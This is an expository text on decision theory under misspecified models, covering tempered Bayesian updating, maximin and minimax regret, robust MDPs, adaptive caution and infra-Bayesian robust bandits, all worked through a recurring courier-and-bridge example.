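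These theorems are about prediction and leave open whether an agent that plans with a universal prior would ignore the Morse-code promises. Such an agent must weigh rewards it would receive only if it complied, and a large enough promised reward may outweigh its small probability. Exact universal induction is also uncomputable, so a real agent could at best approximate it.

### Slower updating

One partial remedy is *tempered* updating, in which the agent raises each hypothesis's likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior. Setting η = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and setting η = 0 ignores the data. For the courier with hypothesized closure rates of 0.1 and 0.9 and a true rate of 0.45, the odds after 50 typical days are 3 to 1 with η = 0.1, compared with 59,000 to 1 under ordinary updating. The courier's overall closure probability is then 0.3, so the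 courier takes the road.

Tempering with a fixed η only postpones the mistake, because it makes the posterior concentrate more slowly without changing what it concentrates on. After 500 typical days the odds are again 59,000 to 1, and the courier takes the bridge.

The courier can instead choose η by checking which value would have given the best forecasts in the past. Here that value is close to zero. A forecast that stays near 0.5 has a logarithmic loss of about 1 bit a day, compared with about 1.6 bits for a forecast of 0.1. The mixture of the two wrong hypotheses predicts better than either one, so the courier does better by not settling on one. But a small η slows learning when one of the hypotheses is right. If the true rate were 0.1, a courier with η = 0.01 would take the road for about 110 days before switching to the bridge.

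Tempering is most clearly justified when the model counts the same evidence several times. Suppose the bridge's state can change only every five days, but the courier's model treats the days as independent. The true closure rate is 0.3, and the courier initially considers 0.3 four times as likely as the alternative, 0.1. If the first ten days are all open, which has a 49% chance, ordinary updating makes 0.1 about three times as likely as 0.3, and the courier takes the bridge. But the ten days contain only two independent observations. With η = 1/5, the courier counts each independent observation once, still considers 0.3 more likely, and takes the road.

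A more radical change is to judge each hypothesis by the reward the agent would have earned by acting on it. *Generalised* Bayesian updating allows this by replacing the logarithmic score with another measure of success. In the original example, acting on a rate of 0.1 means taking the bridge, which earns −175 over 50 typical days, and acting on a rate of 0.9 means taking the road, which earns 200. If the courier weights each hypothesis by exp(0.01 × reward), the odds are about 43 to 1 in favour of 0.9, and the courier takes the road.

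To do this, the courier has to know what each route would have earned, even on days when they took the other one. The resulting weights are also fitted to one set of rewards. Suppose an insurer offers to pay the courier 10 whenever the bridge is closed, for a premium of 7 a day. A courier who believes the closure rate is 0.9 expects to gain about 2 a day from the insurance, but would lose 2.5 a day on average.

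## Choosing actions against a set of possible models

A courier without a reliable estimate of the closure rate may still know which rates are possible. Suppose the evidence allows any rate from 0.05 to 0.3 and gives no reason to think some rates more likely than others. This is *Knightian uncertainty*, meaning that the agent assigns no probabilities to the possible rates. The courier can represent it with a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions used in place of a single distribution. The routes rank differently under different distributions in the set, so the courier also needs a rule for choosing a route.

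### Maximin and minimax regret

*Maximin* chooses the action whose worst expected reward over the set is best. *Minimax regret* instead compares each action with the best one for each possible rate, and chooses the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. The two rules disagree about the courier's routes:

| Route | Reward at a rate of 0.05 | Reward at a rate of 0.3 | Worst reward | Largest regret |
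|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 8.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Road | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |

Under maximin, the courier takes the road, because its worst-case payoff is 4 and the bridge's is 1. Under minimax regret, the courier takes the bridge, because its largest regret is 3 and the road's is 4.5. If the courier may randomise, taking the bridge with probability 0.6 lowers the largest expected regret to 1.8.

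The standard justification for maximin comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), who proved that an agent's preferences meet a certain list of conditions exactly when it acts as if it applied maximin to some credal set. The distinctive condition is that the agent likes to hedge. Suppose one ticket pays 10 if a bridge is open tomorrow, another pays 10 if it is closed, and the probability of closure could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Each ticket guarantees an expected reward of only 4, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them guarantees 5. An agent with a single closure probability would never strictly prefer the coin toss to both tickets, since at least one of them would be worth 5 or more.

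Unlike maximin, minimax regret accounts for how much the courier gives up when the closure rate is low, but its ranking of two actions can depend on a third. Suppose a repair firm offers the courier a day's work that gives 35 if the bridge is closed and −5 if it is open. At a closure rate of 0.3 this job is worth 7, so the bridge's largest regret rises from 3 to 6. The road's largest regret is still 4.5 and the job's is 11.5, so the courier turns down the job but now takes the road instead of the bridge. Maximin doesn't have this problem, since an action's worst reward doesn't depend on the alternatives.

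### A penalty for unlikely models

Both rules treat every rate in the set alike and ignore every rate outside it. The economists Hansen and Sargent proposed a more gradual rule in 2001. The agent starts from one model, P, and imagines an opponent who replaces it with another distribution, Q, to reduce the reward. The opponent pays a penalty of θ times the relative entropy between Q and P, so an action's value is

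min over Q of { E_Q[R] + θ D(Q, P) }.

The opponent's best choice multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(−R/θ) and rescales the results to add up to 1, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Substituting this choice into the expression gives

−θ log E_P[exp(−R/θ)].

A small θ makes distortions cheap and the agent cautious. Suppose the courier's model puts the closure probability at 0.1:

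| θ | Closure probability in the opponent's model | Value of the bridge | Days of records needed to tell the two models apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 | 6.56 | about 630 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 4.03 | about 15 |
| 10 | 0.69 | −0.68 | about 3 |

The last column gives the number of days of records it would typically take to favour the opponent's model by 20 to 1 if that model were true, which offers one way to choose θ. If a courier has a month of records that fit a rate of 0.1, those records are good evidence against a rate of 0.69 but not against 0.13, so θ = 10 would be too cautious but θ = 100 would not.

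The value approaches the ordinary expected reward of 7 as θ grows, and −20, the worst outcome possible under the model, as θ shrinks towards zero. The right θ depends on the units of reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the agent's choices as halving θ.

The same formula describes an agent who trusts the model completely but dislikes variable rewards. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains that many measures of risk can be written as worst cases over a set of models. For example, judging each action by the average of its worst half of outcomes is equivalent to maximin over all models that at most double the probability of any outcome. For the courier, this means a closure probability of up to 0.2, so the bridge is worth 4. An observer therefore can't always tell from the courier's choices whether the courier distrusts the model or dislikes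 risk.

### Robust MDPs

A *robust MDP* has a set of possible transition tables instead of a single one. A policy's robust value is its expected discounted reward under the worst table in the set, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest robust value. For the most common kind of set, the best values satisfy a robust version of the Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a, min over P in U(s, a), of Σ P(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)].

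U(s, a) is the set of possible probability distributions over the next state after action a in state s. At each step the agent picks an action, the imaginary opponent picks the distribution from this set that is worst for the agent, and the process continues from the next state.

Robust planning would have helped the courier who lost about 55 by choosing the wrong contract. Suppose the courier allows for an L1 error of 0.01 in the model of each contract. Then the contract that pays 1 a day could have up to a 1% chance of ending each day, rather than the model's 0.5%, and the contract that pays 0.67 a day could have up to a 0.5% chance, rather than zero. With γ = 0.99, the worst-case values are 50.3 and 44.8, so the courier correctly chooses the first contract.

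The equation assumes that the set is *rectangular*. In an *(s,a)-rectangular* set, the opponent can choose the probabilities for each state and action independently of the others. Grand-Clément shows that with such a set, once the agent's policy is fixed, the opponent faces an ordinary MDP in which each action is a choice of probabilities and the goal is to minimize the agent's reward. The usual methods therefore work, and each round of updates multiplies the remaining error by at most γ.

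In an *s-rectangular* set, the transition probabilities of different actions in the same state can be linked, but those in different states cannot. The agent may then do better by randomising. Suppose exactly one of two bridges is open each morning, and the north bridge's chance of being open could be anything from 0 to 1. A courier who always tries the same bridge may never get across, but one who tosses a coin gets across half the time on average, whatever that chance is. Grand-Clément gives a two-state example in which the best policy chooses an action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. This number is irrational, so the best policy can be awkward to write down exactly.

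*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) studies sets of models described by linear inequalities, which are common in practice. If such a set is (s,a)-rectangular and the discount factor is fixed in advance, a standard method finds an optimal policy in polynomial time. If the discount factor can vary from problem to problem, any polynomial-time method would also solve parity games in polynomial time. These are two-player games on graphs, and their difficulty was a long-standing open question when Pérez wrote. For s-rectangular sets, Pérez proves only that a polynomial amount of memory is enough to decide whether some policy reaches a given value.

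### Why rectangular sets overstate the danger

A rectangular set lets the opponent combine errors that can't occur together. Suppose the river is high each day with the same unknown probability h, between 0.2 and 0.8. On Monday the courier can cross by a ford, which works only when the river is low, and on Tuesday by a boat, which floats only when the river is high. Each successful crossing gives 10, and a long detour gives 3 on either day. The expected total from attempting both crossings is 10(1 − h) + 10h = 10, whatever h is.

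The robust Bellman equation sets h separately for each day, to 0.8 on Monday and 0.2 on Tuesday. Each crossing is then worth 2, and the two together are worth 4, so the courier takes the detour on both days and earns 6 instead of 10.

This problem is hard to avoid because the equation computes the worst probabilities separately for each state, ignoring any link between states. Grand-Clément proves that, for a convex set, the equation gives the right answer for all rewards, starting states and discount factors only if the set is s-rectangular.

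The equation can also miss the value of learning. Suppose one of two bridges has been demolished, but the courier doesn't know which. Getting across gives 10 and failing gives 0. A courier who tosses a coin every morning averages 5 a day. If the courier can remember the first attempt, it shows which bridge is standing, and the courier gets 10 every day after that. Grand-Clément uses a similar example to show that the best policy may depend on the history, even when the set contains only two models. The robust Bellman equation gives 5 a day because it in effect adds models in which the standing bridge changes at random from day to day.

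### Sets that link different states

When a set links the probabilities in different states, even finding the worst-case reward of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. Grand-Clément gives a proof based on a tour of towns. Only one town gives a reward, so the opponent tries to keep the agent away from it for as long as possible. For each town, the opponent must choose probabilities of moving there from the other towns that add up to 1. Under this constraint, the opponent does best by sending the agent through every other town exactly once before it returns. Deciding whether the roads allow such a tour is a well-known NP-hard problem. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that finding the best policy is also NP-hard in general, whether or not the set is convex.

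Some linked sets are easier to handle. In a *factor model*, every row of the transition table is a known mixture of a few unknown distributions, which might represent the effects of different kinds of weather. If the rewards don't depend on the next state, the agent can find the best policy efficiently. But Grand-Clément shows that the worst-case values in this case are the same as for a larger (s,a)-rectangular set, so the factor model is no less pessimistic. If the rewards do depend on the next state, the problem can be NP-hard even with a single unknown distribution.

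A more useful restriction limits how often the opponent can interfere. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, the probabilities can differ from the agent's estimate at most k times. Suppose the closure probability is 0.1 on most days but could be 0.3 on up to three days in a 30-day month. Taking the bridge every day is worth at least 27 × 7 + 3 × 1 = 192, compared with 120 for the road. A rectangular set would allow a probability of 0.3 every day, so the bridge would be guaranteed to be worth only 30.

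The agent can solve this kind of problem by adding the number of departures so far to the state, but it must know when a departure has happened. As Grand-Clément points out, an agent normally sees only the next state, not the probabilities behind it. The courier could use the method if the bridge authority announced the unusual days afterwards, but not if the courier could only see whether the bridge was open.

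### Choosing the size of the set

In practice, the set usually contains every table within some distance of an estimate, and the designer chooses that distance based on the amount of data. If the bridge closes on 2 of 20 days, a 95% confidence interval for its closure rate runs from about 0.03 to 0.30, and the maximin choice is the road. If it closes on 10 of 100 days, the interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.17. The bridge is then worth at least 4.8 and becomes the maximin choice.

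If the true table is in the set, the agent's policy earns at least its worst-case value. The probability of earning at least that value is therefore no lower than the probability that the set contains the true table. But covering a whole table requires wider intervals than covering a single entry. With 100 independent intervals at the 95% level, the chance that all of them are right is only 0.6%. To raise it to 95%, each interval has to be about 1.8 times as wide. The maximin agent then plans as if every estimate were wrong by this larger amount, each in the most harmful direction.

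If the true model lies outside the set, the guarantee no longer holds, but any shortfall grows gradually with the model's distance from the set. Suppose the courier considers rates from 0.05 to 0.15, which makes the bridge worth at least 5.5. If the true rate is 0.3, the bridge is worth 1. The true rate is 0.15 outside the set, and the shortfall is 30 times that distance, or 4.5. By the simulation lemma, the shortfall in an MDP is likewise at most proportional to the L1 distance between the true table and the nearest one in the set.

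How a designer measures distance can matter more than the size of the set. Relative entropy is infinite if the true model allows an outcome that the agent's model rules out, so the Hansen–Sargent rule excludes such outcomes. The rule would make no difference for the simulated cart whose model lacked a wall, because that model is deterministic and the formula gives each plan exactly its predicted reward, however small θ is. An L1 set would allow outcomes the model rules out, but everywhere, not only at the wall.

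Appel and Kosoy raise a related objection to most work on learning in robust MDPs. This work needs a good simulator to begin with, because it assumes that the agent trains in one and that the real world lies within a fixed distance of it. They want sets of models with other shapes, which the agent learns from experience in the real environment. For example, a household robot could have precise probabilities for how objects move and a wide set of models for what people do.

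### Caution that grows with unexplained evidence

Lanzani proposes an agent that adjusts θ by checking how well its models explain what it has seen. The agent updates its beliefs about the models by Bayes' rule, applies the Hansen–Sargent formula to each model, and averages the results. To set θ, it compares its best-fitting model with the best fit that any model could achieve. Let L be the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that these two models give to the data. After t observations, the agent sets

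θ = c × t / L,

where c is a constant that measures its tolerance. If one of its models is right, L/t tends to zero and θ grows without limit, so the agent ends up maximising expected reward. If all its models are wrong, L/t settles at the relative entropy between the truth and the closest model, and the agent remains cautious.

The courier who considered only closure rates of 0.1 and 0.9 took the bridge every day when the true rate was 0.45. With Lanzani's rule, L/t settles at 0.41, so θ is about 10 for c = 4. At this θ, the courier is cautious enough to prefer the road, even while still believing that the rate is 0.1. If the true rate is 0.12, L/t is only 0.002 and θ is about 1,900, so the courier rightly keeps taking the bridge.

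Lanzani also considers agents whose caution responds to L/t less or more strongly than this. If the behaviour of a misspecified agent settles down, it takes one of three forms:

| The agent's caution, 1/θ | Long-run behaviour | Choice at a true rate of 0.45 | Choice at a true rate of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes negligible compared with L/t | Maximises expected reward under the closest model (a Berk-Nash equilibrium) | Bridge (−3.5) | Bridge (6.4) |
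| Stays proportional to L/t | Follows the Hansen–Sargent rule with a steady θ | Road (4) | Bridge (6.4) |
| Outgrows L/t without limit | Follows maximin over all distributions on the outcomes its models allow | Road (4) | Road (4) |

The numbers in brackets are the courier's average rewards, with c = 4 for the proportional rule. A lenient agent may earn less than it could have guaranteed, while a demanding agent treats any small imperfection as a reason to expect the worst. Lanzani proves that the proportional rule can avoid both failures to within any chosen margin, if c is small enough and the same model fits best whatever the agent does. Any rule that is always more lenient or always more demanding fails in some problem. The right c depends on the problem, so the designer still has to choose it.

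The agent's behaviour may also never settle. Suppose the courier has only one model, with a closure rate of 0.1, and sees the bridge only when crossing it. The true rate is again 0.45. Repeated crossings show how badly the model fits, so the courier switches to the road. On the road nothing contradicts the model, so L/t falls and the courier eventually tries the bridge again. In the long run θ stays near 20, where the two routes look equally good. With c = 4, the courier takes the bridge on about half the days and averages only 0.3. With c = 0.4, the bridge's share falls to about 5% and the average rises to 3.6. Lanzani uses such cycles to explain why central banks alternate between aggressive and conservative policies.

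*Complexity and Misspecification* (Fudenberg and Mudekereza, 2026) removes the cycles by adding μ times the entropy of Q to the imaginary opponent's penalty, so the opponent prefers distributions concentrated on a few outcomes. In a problem with one safe and one risky action, a large enough μ makes the agent settle on one of them. However, the extra term can raise an action's value because of randomness that doesn't affect its payoff. In the paper's example, the safe action gives 0.4 under either of two equally likely outcomes, but with μ = 0.4 the formula adds about 0.28 to its value.

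As the agent becomes more cautious, the rule moves it towards actions with less at stake, which helps only if its original mistake was to take on too much. The worker who mistakes a progressive tax for a flat one works too much. When the tax bills don't fit the model, the worker wants less income at stake, which reduces the error. Lanzani contrasts this with a buyer who doesn't realise that sellers accept low bids mainly for poor goods. This buyer already bids too little, and caution can make buying look even less attractive.

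### Objections to worst-case reasoning

Maximin gives no guidance if the set is too large. If the courier can't rule out a flood that would cover every route, all routes may have the same worst case, which leaves no basis for choosing between them. Supporters reply that the set should contain only models that the evidence leaves open. They also don't claim that the world is hostile. In a passage that Lanzani quotes, Hansen and colleagues describe the imaginary opponent as a tool for testing how fragile a decision rule is.

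Maximin can also stop an agent from learning, which is a more serious form of paralysis. Suppose the closure rate is fixed somewhere between 0.05 and 0.3, and the courier sees the bridge only when crossing it. If the rate is 0.3, each crossing loses 3 on average compared with the road, so the policy with the best worst case is to always take the road, even if the courier has 1,000 days to benefit from what it learns. Minimax regret handles this better. The courier could cross for 50 days and continue only if the bridge was closed on 10 of them or fewer. This plan's expected regret over the 1,000 days is below 500 at every rate in the range, compared with up to 4,500 for always taking the road and 3,000 for always taking the bridge.

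Critics also object that the boundaries of the set are arbitrary. Under maximin, the courier takes the bridge if the highest closure rate in the set is 0.19 and the road if it is 0.21, whatever else the set contains. A Bayesian prior is often arbitrary too, but a small change in the prior usually has a small effect on the estimated values. One reply is that the courier doesn't need to know the exact boundary, only whether it is above or below 0.2. If the evidence isn't enough to determine even that, the value of the bridge under the Hansen–Sargent rule at least changes smoothly with θ.

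The last objection is that a worst-case agent may abandon its own plans. On Monday the courier at the river sees that using the ford and then the boat is worth 10 whatever h is. By Tuesday the courier has already used the ford, and the boat alone is worth only 2 in the worst case, so the courier takes the detour, which is worth 3. Seeing Monday's water level doesn't change this, because one observation can't rule out any value of h. Using the ford and then the detour guarantees only 5, while taking the detour on both days gives 6, so a courier who foresees the change of mind will never use the ford.

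The agent can choose a whole policy at the start and keep to it. This gives the courier 10, but finding the best policy may be NP-hard. Another solution is to use a rectangular set, which removes the conflict between Monday and Tuesday by undervaluing the crossings on both days. The Hansen–Sargent rule with a fixed θ is a compromise. For total reward over a fixed number of steps, the relative entropy of a sequence is the sum of the expected relative entropies at each step, so the agent can plan backwards and will not want to change its plan later. The rule still lets the opponent distort each day separately. With h = 1/2 in the model and θ = 10, it values the two crossings at 7.6 in total, which is less than their true value of 10 but enough for the courier to prefer them to the detour.

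## Learning hypotheses that describe only some regularities

Maximin requires a set of possible models. So far the courier has started with this set, but an agent can also learn it. The agent begins with many hypotheses, each of which limits what the environment can do without describing it completely, and learns from experience which limits hold.

Suppose one of the courier's hypotheses is that the bridge is closed on at most 15% of weekdays, with no limit on weekends. The bridge is then worth at least 5.5 on a weekday. On weekends it could always be closed, so the most the courier can guarantee is 4, by taking the road. A courier who takes the bridge on weekdays and the road on weekends averages at least (5 × 5.5 + 2 × 4)/7 ≈ 5.07 a day, whatever happens to the bridge on weekends. A Bayesian courier would need hypotheses that also give probabilities for weekends, and would lose the usual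 guarantees if all of those hypotheses were wrong.

Since 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning and decision-making built on hypotheses of this kind. Its simplest setting is the *robust bandit*, which *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced under the name "imprecise bandit".

### Regret against a guarantee

In a robust bandit, each hypothesis h assigns to every action x a credal set h(x) of probability distributions over outcomes. One hypothesis, h\*, is true, but the learner doesn't know which. Each of the T rounds has three steps:

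1. The learner chooses an action x.
2. An imaginary adversary picks any distribution in h\*(x).
3. The learner sees an outcome y drawn from that distribution and receives the reward r(x, y).

The adversary can make a different choice each round, based on the whole history. An action can also be a plan for several steps. For the courier, an action could be a choice of route for each day of the week, with the week's record as the outcome.

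The guaranteed value of an action under h is its expected reward for the worst distribution in h(x), and V_h is the highest guaranteed value of any action. Regret compares the learner's reward with this guarantee for the true hypothesis:

R_T = T × V_h\* − E[total reward].

Over 100 weeks, the weekday hypothesis guarantees 3,550. A courier who earns 3,400 while learning has a regret of 150, and one who earns 4,000 through luck has a regret of −450. The aim is a learner whose regret grows more slowly than T under every hypothesis, so that the average regret per round tends to zero.

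This benchmark is weaker than the usual one. If the bridge is always open on weekends, the best plan averages 6.79 a day, but a courier who earns 5.07 has no regret under this benchmark. Kosoy accepts this weakness in exchange for assuming so little. Stronger benchmarks can be too hard to meet. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of robust MDPs in which regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length. *Agnostic* learning, the standard way to do without realizability, makes no assumption about the environment and aims to do as well as the best policy in some class. According to Kosoy and Pathak, it usually needs too much data in reinforcement learning, and it can fail even in bandits when the class is infinite.

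Several partial hypotheses can be true at once, whereas two complete models that give different probabilities can't. Suppose the bridge closes with probability 0.12 on each weekday and never on Sundays. Then "at most 15% of weekdays", "at most 20% of weekdays" and "never on Sundays" are all true, and they guarantee earnings of 5.07, 4 and 4.86 a day respectively. Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret on every hypothesis will earn at least about as much as the highest of these guarantees. The learner doesn't have to decide which hypothesis is right.

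However, such a learner doesn't automatically combine its hypotheses. The 15% limit and the open Sundays together guarantee 5.93, but the courier can count on this only if their combination is also one of the hypotheses.

The same idea applies to prediction without actions, which Kosoy has studied as *ambiguous online learning*. Kosoy and Pathak describe a framework in which each hypothesis gives a set of possible labels for every case, and the learner tries to guess a label from the true hypothesis's set. For example, a hypothesis about handwriting might allow a stroke to be either a 1 or a 7. The learner is compared with one who already knows this but can't tell which digit the writer meant, so both will sometimes guess wrong.

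### Traffic lights and symptoms

A learner with only a few actions doesn't need hypotheses. Exp3, a standard method, gets nearly as much reward as the best fixed action in hindsight, even against an adversary. That action gets at least as much reward as any true hypothesis guarantees. A courier could run Exp3 separately for weekdays and weekends. A learner needs hypotheses when it has too many actions to try each one.

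Kosoy gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights every day. One road runs from a residential district to the beach, another runs from the district to the cinema, and a third crosses both. If a light is red for r seconds and green for g, a driver meets a red light with probability r/(r + g) and then waits r/2 on average, so the average wait is r²/(2(r + g)). The residents make a roughly constant number of leisure trips, but the split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. A hypothesis fixes the average total and leaves the split open. In the worst case everyone takes the road with the longer wait, so the city gets the best guarantee by making the two waits equal.

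Ordinary bandit methods assume that each setting has a fixed distribution of outcomes, but here the distribution changes with the weather. Methods for adversarial bandits with infinitely many actions usually assume that the reward changes smoothly with the action, but drivers may suddenly switch roads once a light gets too long. Kosoy assumes that the *set* of possible outcomes depends on the action in a regular way.

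Another example is a doctor who adjusts a patient's doses every month. Studies show how the doses affect symptom A, and how they affect symptom C given the presence or absence of A and B. Nobody can predict symptom B. A hypothesis here fixes the conditional probabilities of A and C and leaves those of B free.

For the main results, Kosoy requires that each hypothesis consist of equations about the average outcome. "At most 15%" is an inequality, so it doesn't qualify. When the only outcome is whether the bridge is open or closed, an equation can fix the closure probability exactly or leave it unconstrained. The nearest permitted hypothesis is that the bridge closes with probability exactly 0.15 on each weekday. It guarantees the same 5.07 but is true in fewer environments.

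The restriction exists because inequalities can be very hard to learn. Kosoy constructs a family of hypotheses in D dimensions that are close to pure inequalities, and proves that the regret over N rounds is at least of order N^((D−3)/(D−1)). The exponent is 0.8 for D = 11 and 0.98 for D = 101, so the learner makes almost no progress in high dimensions. A courier with a few routes can still use Exp3 instead.

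Kosoy's algorithm for hypotheses made of equations keeps a set of hypotheses that still fit the data. It repeatedly picks the most optimistic hypothesis in the set and plays the best action for it until the average outcome is informative enough to shrink the set. Over N rounds, its regret grows as √N, up to logarithmic factors, or only as log N if a clear gap separates the hypotheses that recommend different actions. Kosoy left open how much computation the algorithm takes.

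### Learning with an ellipsoid

Kosoy and Pathak found a case that a learner can handle in polynomial time. The actions fill a ball, the outcomes fill another ball, and the reward is linear in both. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the action x to the expected outcome y:

Cy + Bx + d = 0.

The adversary may choose any distribution whose average outcome satisfies these equations. The learner has to discover the matrices B and C and the vector d, or at least the facts about them that affect its reward.

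Kosoy and Pathak combine the action and outcome into one vector, w = (1, x, y). The equations are linear in w, so every permitted w lies in a subspace L. If the learner could see exact averages, each observation in a new direction would reveal another dimension of L. The learner never discovers a direction that the adversary never uses, but it loses nothing by missing that direction.

Real observations are noisy, so the learner instead maintains an ellipsoid, the set of vectors with wᵀV⁻¹w ≤ 1 for a matrix V. The ellipsoid starts as a ball of radius 1/√n and gets longer in the directions the data support. The learner works in blocks of n rounds:

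1. For each action x, it finds the outcomes y for which (1, x, y) lies inside the ellipsoid. These are the averages it currently considers possible.
2. If some action has no such outcome, the learner plays that action for the whole block. Otherwise it plays the action with the best worst-case reward over the outcomes it considers possible.
3. It averages the n outcomes to get ȳ and checks whether w̄ = (1, x, ȳ) lies inside the ellipsoid.
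4. If w̄ lies outside, it replaces V with V + w̄w̄ᵀ, which stretches the ellipsoid to include w̄. Otherwise it changes nothing.

The learner starts by assuming that the adversary has few options, so it is too optimistic about each action. If a block's outcome is one the learner considered possible, the reward is at least as high as the learner expected. If not, the reward may be lower, but the ellipsoid grows and the learner won't make quite the same mistake again.

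Kosoy and Pathak turn this into a regret bound by counting the two kinds of block. Each block of the first kind more than doubles the determinant of V, which can't grow very large, so the number of these blocks is at most proportional to log n. Each adds regret of at most order n. In the other blocks, the learner's only error comes from noise in averages of n observations, which is about 1/√n per round. Total regret is therefore of order n + T/√n, up to logarithmic factors, and the best block length is about T^(2/3). For a million rounds, this gives blocks of 10,000 rounds and regret of order 10,000.

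The bound also depends on how the solutions of the equations cut through the ball of outcomes. For example, if a line passes 0.99 from the centre of a circle of radius 1, the part inside the circle is about 0.28 long. Moving the line outwards by 0.01 shrinks this part to a single point. If the line instead passes through the centre, the same shift shortens the part inside by less than 0.01%. Kosoy and Pathak exclude hypotheses whose solutions are too close to being tangent to the ball, because a tiny error in the equations could then greatly change what the adversary can do.

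A second version of the algorithm reduces the regret to order √T, or about 1,000 for a million rounds. It replaces the sharp edge of the ellipsoid with a gradual penalty and scores each action by

min over y of [r(x, y) + λ wᵀV⁻¹w].

An outcome far outside the ellipsoid now counts as a smaller threat instead of none. The learner also ends a block as soon as n × w̄ᵀV⁻¹w̄ reaches 1, so it doesn't keep playing an action whose outcomes have already departed from its predictions. Each block of length n adds about λ + n/λ to the regret. There are about log T blocks, so choosing λ = √T gives total regret of order √T. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, working from Kosoy and Pathak's notes. No learner can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and already require it.

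To choose an action, the learner has to maximise a quantity that is itself a minimum. Kosoy and Pathak use duality to rewrite the minimum as a maximum. This leaves a single quadratic optimisation problem with six constraints, however many dimensions there are, and a known method solves such problems to any accuracy in polynomial time.

### Where efficient learning stops

Small changes to this setting make the problem NP-hard. Kosoy and Pathak prove this for three of them:

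- The outcomes fill a *simplex*, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, instead of a ball.
- The actions fill a polytope, such as a cube, instead of a ball.
- The coefficients of the outcome in the equations can depend on the action.

In these cases, finding the best action is hard even when the learner knows the true hypothesis. For the first two, Kosoy and Pathak encode the *maximum cut* problem, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The network determines the hypothesis, and the highest guaranteed reward gives the size of the largest cut. An efficient learner would also provide a way to solve this problem. If one simulated it against the worst-case adversary for long enough, an action picked at random from those it played would probably be nearly the best.

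The first two changes matter because many natural problems have these shapes. The possible probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex, as with the doctor's eight combinations of symptoms. Traffic lights whose durations each have a minimum and a maximum have a box of possible settings. These are worst-case results about how difficulty grows with problem size, so they don't show that a case with eight outcomes is hard. But a learner for a large city's traffic lights can't rely on the polynomial-time guarantee.

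Learning can be hard even when planning is easy. Suppose a hypothesis specifies a group of k people who are all friends with each other and leaves open who else is friends with whom. In each round the learner names k people, sees the whole network of friendships, and earns the share of pairs in its group who are friends. A learner that knew the hypothesis would name that group. But the adversary can show the same network every round, and the learner then has to find k mutual friends in it to achieve low regret. This is the *clique* problem, which is NP-hard.

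### How hard a set of hypotheses is to learn

Appel and Kosoy ask which sets of partial hypotheses a learner can learn at all, setting aside the computing time. They adapt a quantity called the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which measures the conflict between earning reward and gathering information. Suppose the learner's current estimate is M̄, and it chooses actions at random according to a distribution p. Some hypotheses predict almost the same outcomes as M̄ for those actions, so the learner won't be able to rule them out. It should therefore choose p so that its regret is low if any of them is true. In its basic form, the coefficient is the regret that remains:

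min over p, max over M close to M̄, of [best guaranteed reward under M − expected reward of p under M̄].

If this shrinks quickly as "close" is defined more strictly, the learner can always either do well or learn something.

With partial hypotheses, closeness has to be measured in one direction, from the estimate to the hypothesis. An estimate that the bridge closes with probability 0.1 fits the hypothesis "at most 0.15", so its distance to that hypothesis is zero. The distance from the hypothesis to the estimate is not zero, because the hypothesis also allows other probabilities, such as 0 and 0.15. Appel and Kosoy also use a "fuzzy" version of the coefficient with a soft cutoff, in which a hypothesis somewhat too far from the estimate still counts, but with less weight.

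Partial hypotheses also make estimation harder. Suppose the bridge closes 15% of the time, the hypothesis is that it closes at most 15% of the time, and the estimate is 5%. The estimate is consistent with the hypothesis, but it gives the bridge a value of 8.5 when the true value is 5.5. An estimator that is always consistent with the true hypothesis can therefore overestimate the reward. Appel and Kosoy need a separate limit on this overestimation, and they design an estimator that imitates a prediction market.

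The resulting upper and lower bounds on regret don't match exactly, but they are close enough to determine for which sets of hypotheses the regret can grow as T raised to a power below 1.

For robust MDPs with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, the theory gives a regret bound of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3). With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, the new bound is about 450,000 and the earlier one about 2.7 million, ignoring constants. The new bound is smaller when T exceeds S⁷A/H⁶, which is 20 episodes in this example but 200 million with 100 states. Appel and Kosoy's method is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time method can achieve regret of order √T here.

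### Keeping the value of what did not happen

An agent that plans over several days also needs a rule for updating. The obvious rule for a set of models, conditioning each one on what the agent has seen and then applying maximin, led the courier at the river to abandon a good plan. Using the ford on Monday and the boat on Tuesday was worth 10 whatever the probability h of a high river, but on Tuesday the courier switched to the detour, which was worth 3.

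Infra-Bayesianism uses a different rule, which Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, set out for finite problems. Each model in the set becomes a probability distribution μ with a weight λ and an offset b, and it assigns a plan with reward f the value

λ E_μ[f] + b.

After an observation, the agent keeps only the part of μ consistent with it, which multiplies the weight by the observation's probability under the model. The agent then adds to b the reward it would have expected in each case that did not happen, multiplied by that case's probability. It applies maximin to these totals rather than to future reward alone.

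Suppose the river is low on Monday, so the ford works and gives 10. If the river had been high, the ford would have given nothing and the courier would have gone on to take the boat, for an expected 10h. On Tuesday the courier compares these totals:

| Probability h of a high river | Weight | Offset | Total with the boat | Total with the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 | 10.8 |
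| 0.65 | 0.35 | 4.2 | 10 | 8.8 |
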